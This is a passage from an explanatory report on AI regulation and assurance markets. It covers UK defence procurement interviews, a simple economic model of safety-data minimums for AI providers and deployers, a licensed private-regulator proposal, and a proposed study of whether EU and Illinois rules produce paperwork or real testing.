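Governments also buy AI, and their contracts can create demand without a new law. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 interviews with British officials and suppliers. Much like private companies, the interviewees wanted assurance because they needed systems that worked, doubted suppliers' claims and worried about who would take the blame. They also worried about miscarriages of justice and deaths, which a private buyer might not have to pay for.

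Policy requirements added to this demand. The Ministry of Defence has a policy on dependable AI, which interviewees found useful for "anchoring and orientating" discussions, though they wanted more detail. Suppliers similarly complained that high-level guidance calls for safe AI without specifying what a particular system has to achieve, so they don't know what to test.

A rule that requires assurance doesn't necessarily create business for outside firms. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when few firms sold assurance, and they still do most of their assurance themselves. The armed forces have fewer specialists, and several interviewees said outside help was critical. Police forces sent their facial recognition system to the National Physical Laboratory for tests of accuracy and bias, and the laboratory hired a private company. Those tests protect people the system might misidentify,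 who didn't choose to buy the system.

Some of the obstacles were cultural. One interviewee said colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Others described slow purchasing and short contracts, and one said "you can't develop and buy models the same way as tanks". The delays and short contracts make it risky for a small firm to develop a test that only the military needs.

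Public purchasing makes AI safer only to the extent that the people in charge of it want safer AI. A government can also use its buying power against a safeguard, as when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

### Minimum standards in a simple market

Tsoy works out how companies would respond to different rules if a regulator could enforce them perfectly. In the earlier example, the provider supplied 100 units of safety data, which were worth only 10 units to each of the four deployers. Each deployer bought another 90, so each had the equivalent of 100 units behind its model.

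Suppose the government sets a minimum for each deployer's total. A minimum of 90 changes nothing, because the deployers already have 100. A minimum of 120 makes each of them buy 20 more units, at a cost of $200, and reduces accidents by a sixth. This rule lowers market welfare, which leaves out the direct harm to customers, by about $50 overall. If each accident also hurts customers as much as it costs the deployer, and the training can prevent all of that harm, the rule produces a net gain of about $530.

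Enforcing it wouldn't take a large fine. A deployer that secretly stayed at 100 units would save $200 on data but lose $167 more to accidents, for a net gain of $33. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten, a fine of a little over $330 would deter cheating.

A minimum for the provider, by contrast, mainly changes who pays. If the government makes the provider supply 400 units instead of 100, each deployer buys 10 fewer units and its total stays at 100, as explained earlier. The provider spends $300 more, while the deployers spend $400 less on data but pay the provider $200 more in fees.

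The provider would have to supply 14,400 units to bring every deployer to 120 by itself. That would cost $14,400, compared with about $4,500 if the rule applied to deployers. But the provider's data help every deployer at once, so the rule on the provider would be cheaper with more than 16 deployers, and a real provider has far more business customers than that.

A rule for the provider does more when deployers lose nothing from accidents, because nobody then pays for safety data voluntarily and deployers have no spending to cut. Making the provider supply 400 units, which are worth 20 to each deployer, raises the total from almost nothing to 20. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes, but the same reasoning supports duties on the developers of the most powerful models, because their customers spend very little on preventing catastrophes that a rule could replace.

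A government could also raise the total to about 141 units by doubling what accidents cost deployers, for example through fines. A subsidy that halved the price of the deployers' data would have the same effect, but it would cost the government about $2,700. Fines and strict minimums reduce profits, and Tsoy warns that companies may adopt AI more slowly or that the provider may leave the market.

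### Private regulators

Setting a minimum of 120 units is easy in an equation. For real AI systems, officials may not know what to require, and the answer may change every few months. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder quoted earlier, proposed a way around this in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023):

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
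2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every AI company that the law covers has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve the outcome. They could hire engineers at salaries that governments can't pay, and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. One British official whom Karner and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar for defence, where the government would set the thresholds, outside firms would check systems against them, and the government would validate the result.

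AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator, just as polluters in Gujarat got favourable reports from auditors they had chosen. Hadfield and Clark argue that the government therefore has to supervise the regulators closely enough to make leniency unprofitable. They add that it needs several regulators, so that it can close a bad one without leaving the industry unregulated.

Whether this works depends on how easily the government can detect leniency. Suppose a lenient regulator earns an extra $2 million a year, and its licence is worth $20 million. It will be strict only if being lenient brings more than a 10% chance each year of losing the licence. For AI customer-service agents, officials could sample thousands of conversations and would probably notice a bad regulator quickly. Catastrophes are too rare to sample this way, so the government would have to judge regulators by their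 tests and by near misses, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to hire.

Illinois has adopted part of this idea. Developers must hire a private auditor, but they mostly set their own targets.

### Paperwork and safety

Critics of AI rules argue that companies respond to them by producing documents instead of safer systems. The evidence partly supports this. The EU's one finished standard is about procedures, some people in British defence regard assurance as a "box-ticking" exercise, and suppliers often treated the GovAI Coalition's form as an advertisement.

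Documents can still make people safer indirectly. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (California allows 15 days) and to keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years. A victim's lawyer could use these records to prove carelessness, and an insurer could use them to set a premium. Liability and insurance both depend on information that companies have little reason to record voluntarily.

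A comparison between EU countries and the UK could show how much of the spending goes on paperwork. Hiring software would suit this comparison because it is high-risk under the AI Act and companies in both places sell it. Researchers would follow suppliers that sell only in the EU and suppliers that sell only in the UK, starting before the EU's rules take effect in December 2027. They would record spending on documents and on testing separately. They would also give every product the same invented job applications and measure how often it wrongly rejects a qualified person.

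Suppose that over two years EU suppliers increase their spending on documents by 60% and on testing by 20%, while British suppliers increase theirs by 10% and 15%. The rules would seem to have added 50 percentage points to the growth in spending on documents and only 5 to that on testing. The critics would be right about this market if wrongful rejections fell equally in both places, but the documents might have been worth the money if rejections fell much faster in the EU.

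EU suppliers may have started preparing years ago, which would make the rules look less effective than they are. The postponement provides a way to check. If the law caused their testing, EU suppliers should have slowed it when the EU announced the delay, while British suppliers carried on as before.

This method won't work for the largest AI developers, because they sell the same models almost everywhere. The Illinois audits will apply at the same time to all of those with revenue above $500 million. Researchers could compare them with developers just below that threshold, but there may be only a few, and they differ from Anthropic or OpenAI in much more than their legal duties.
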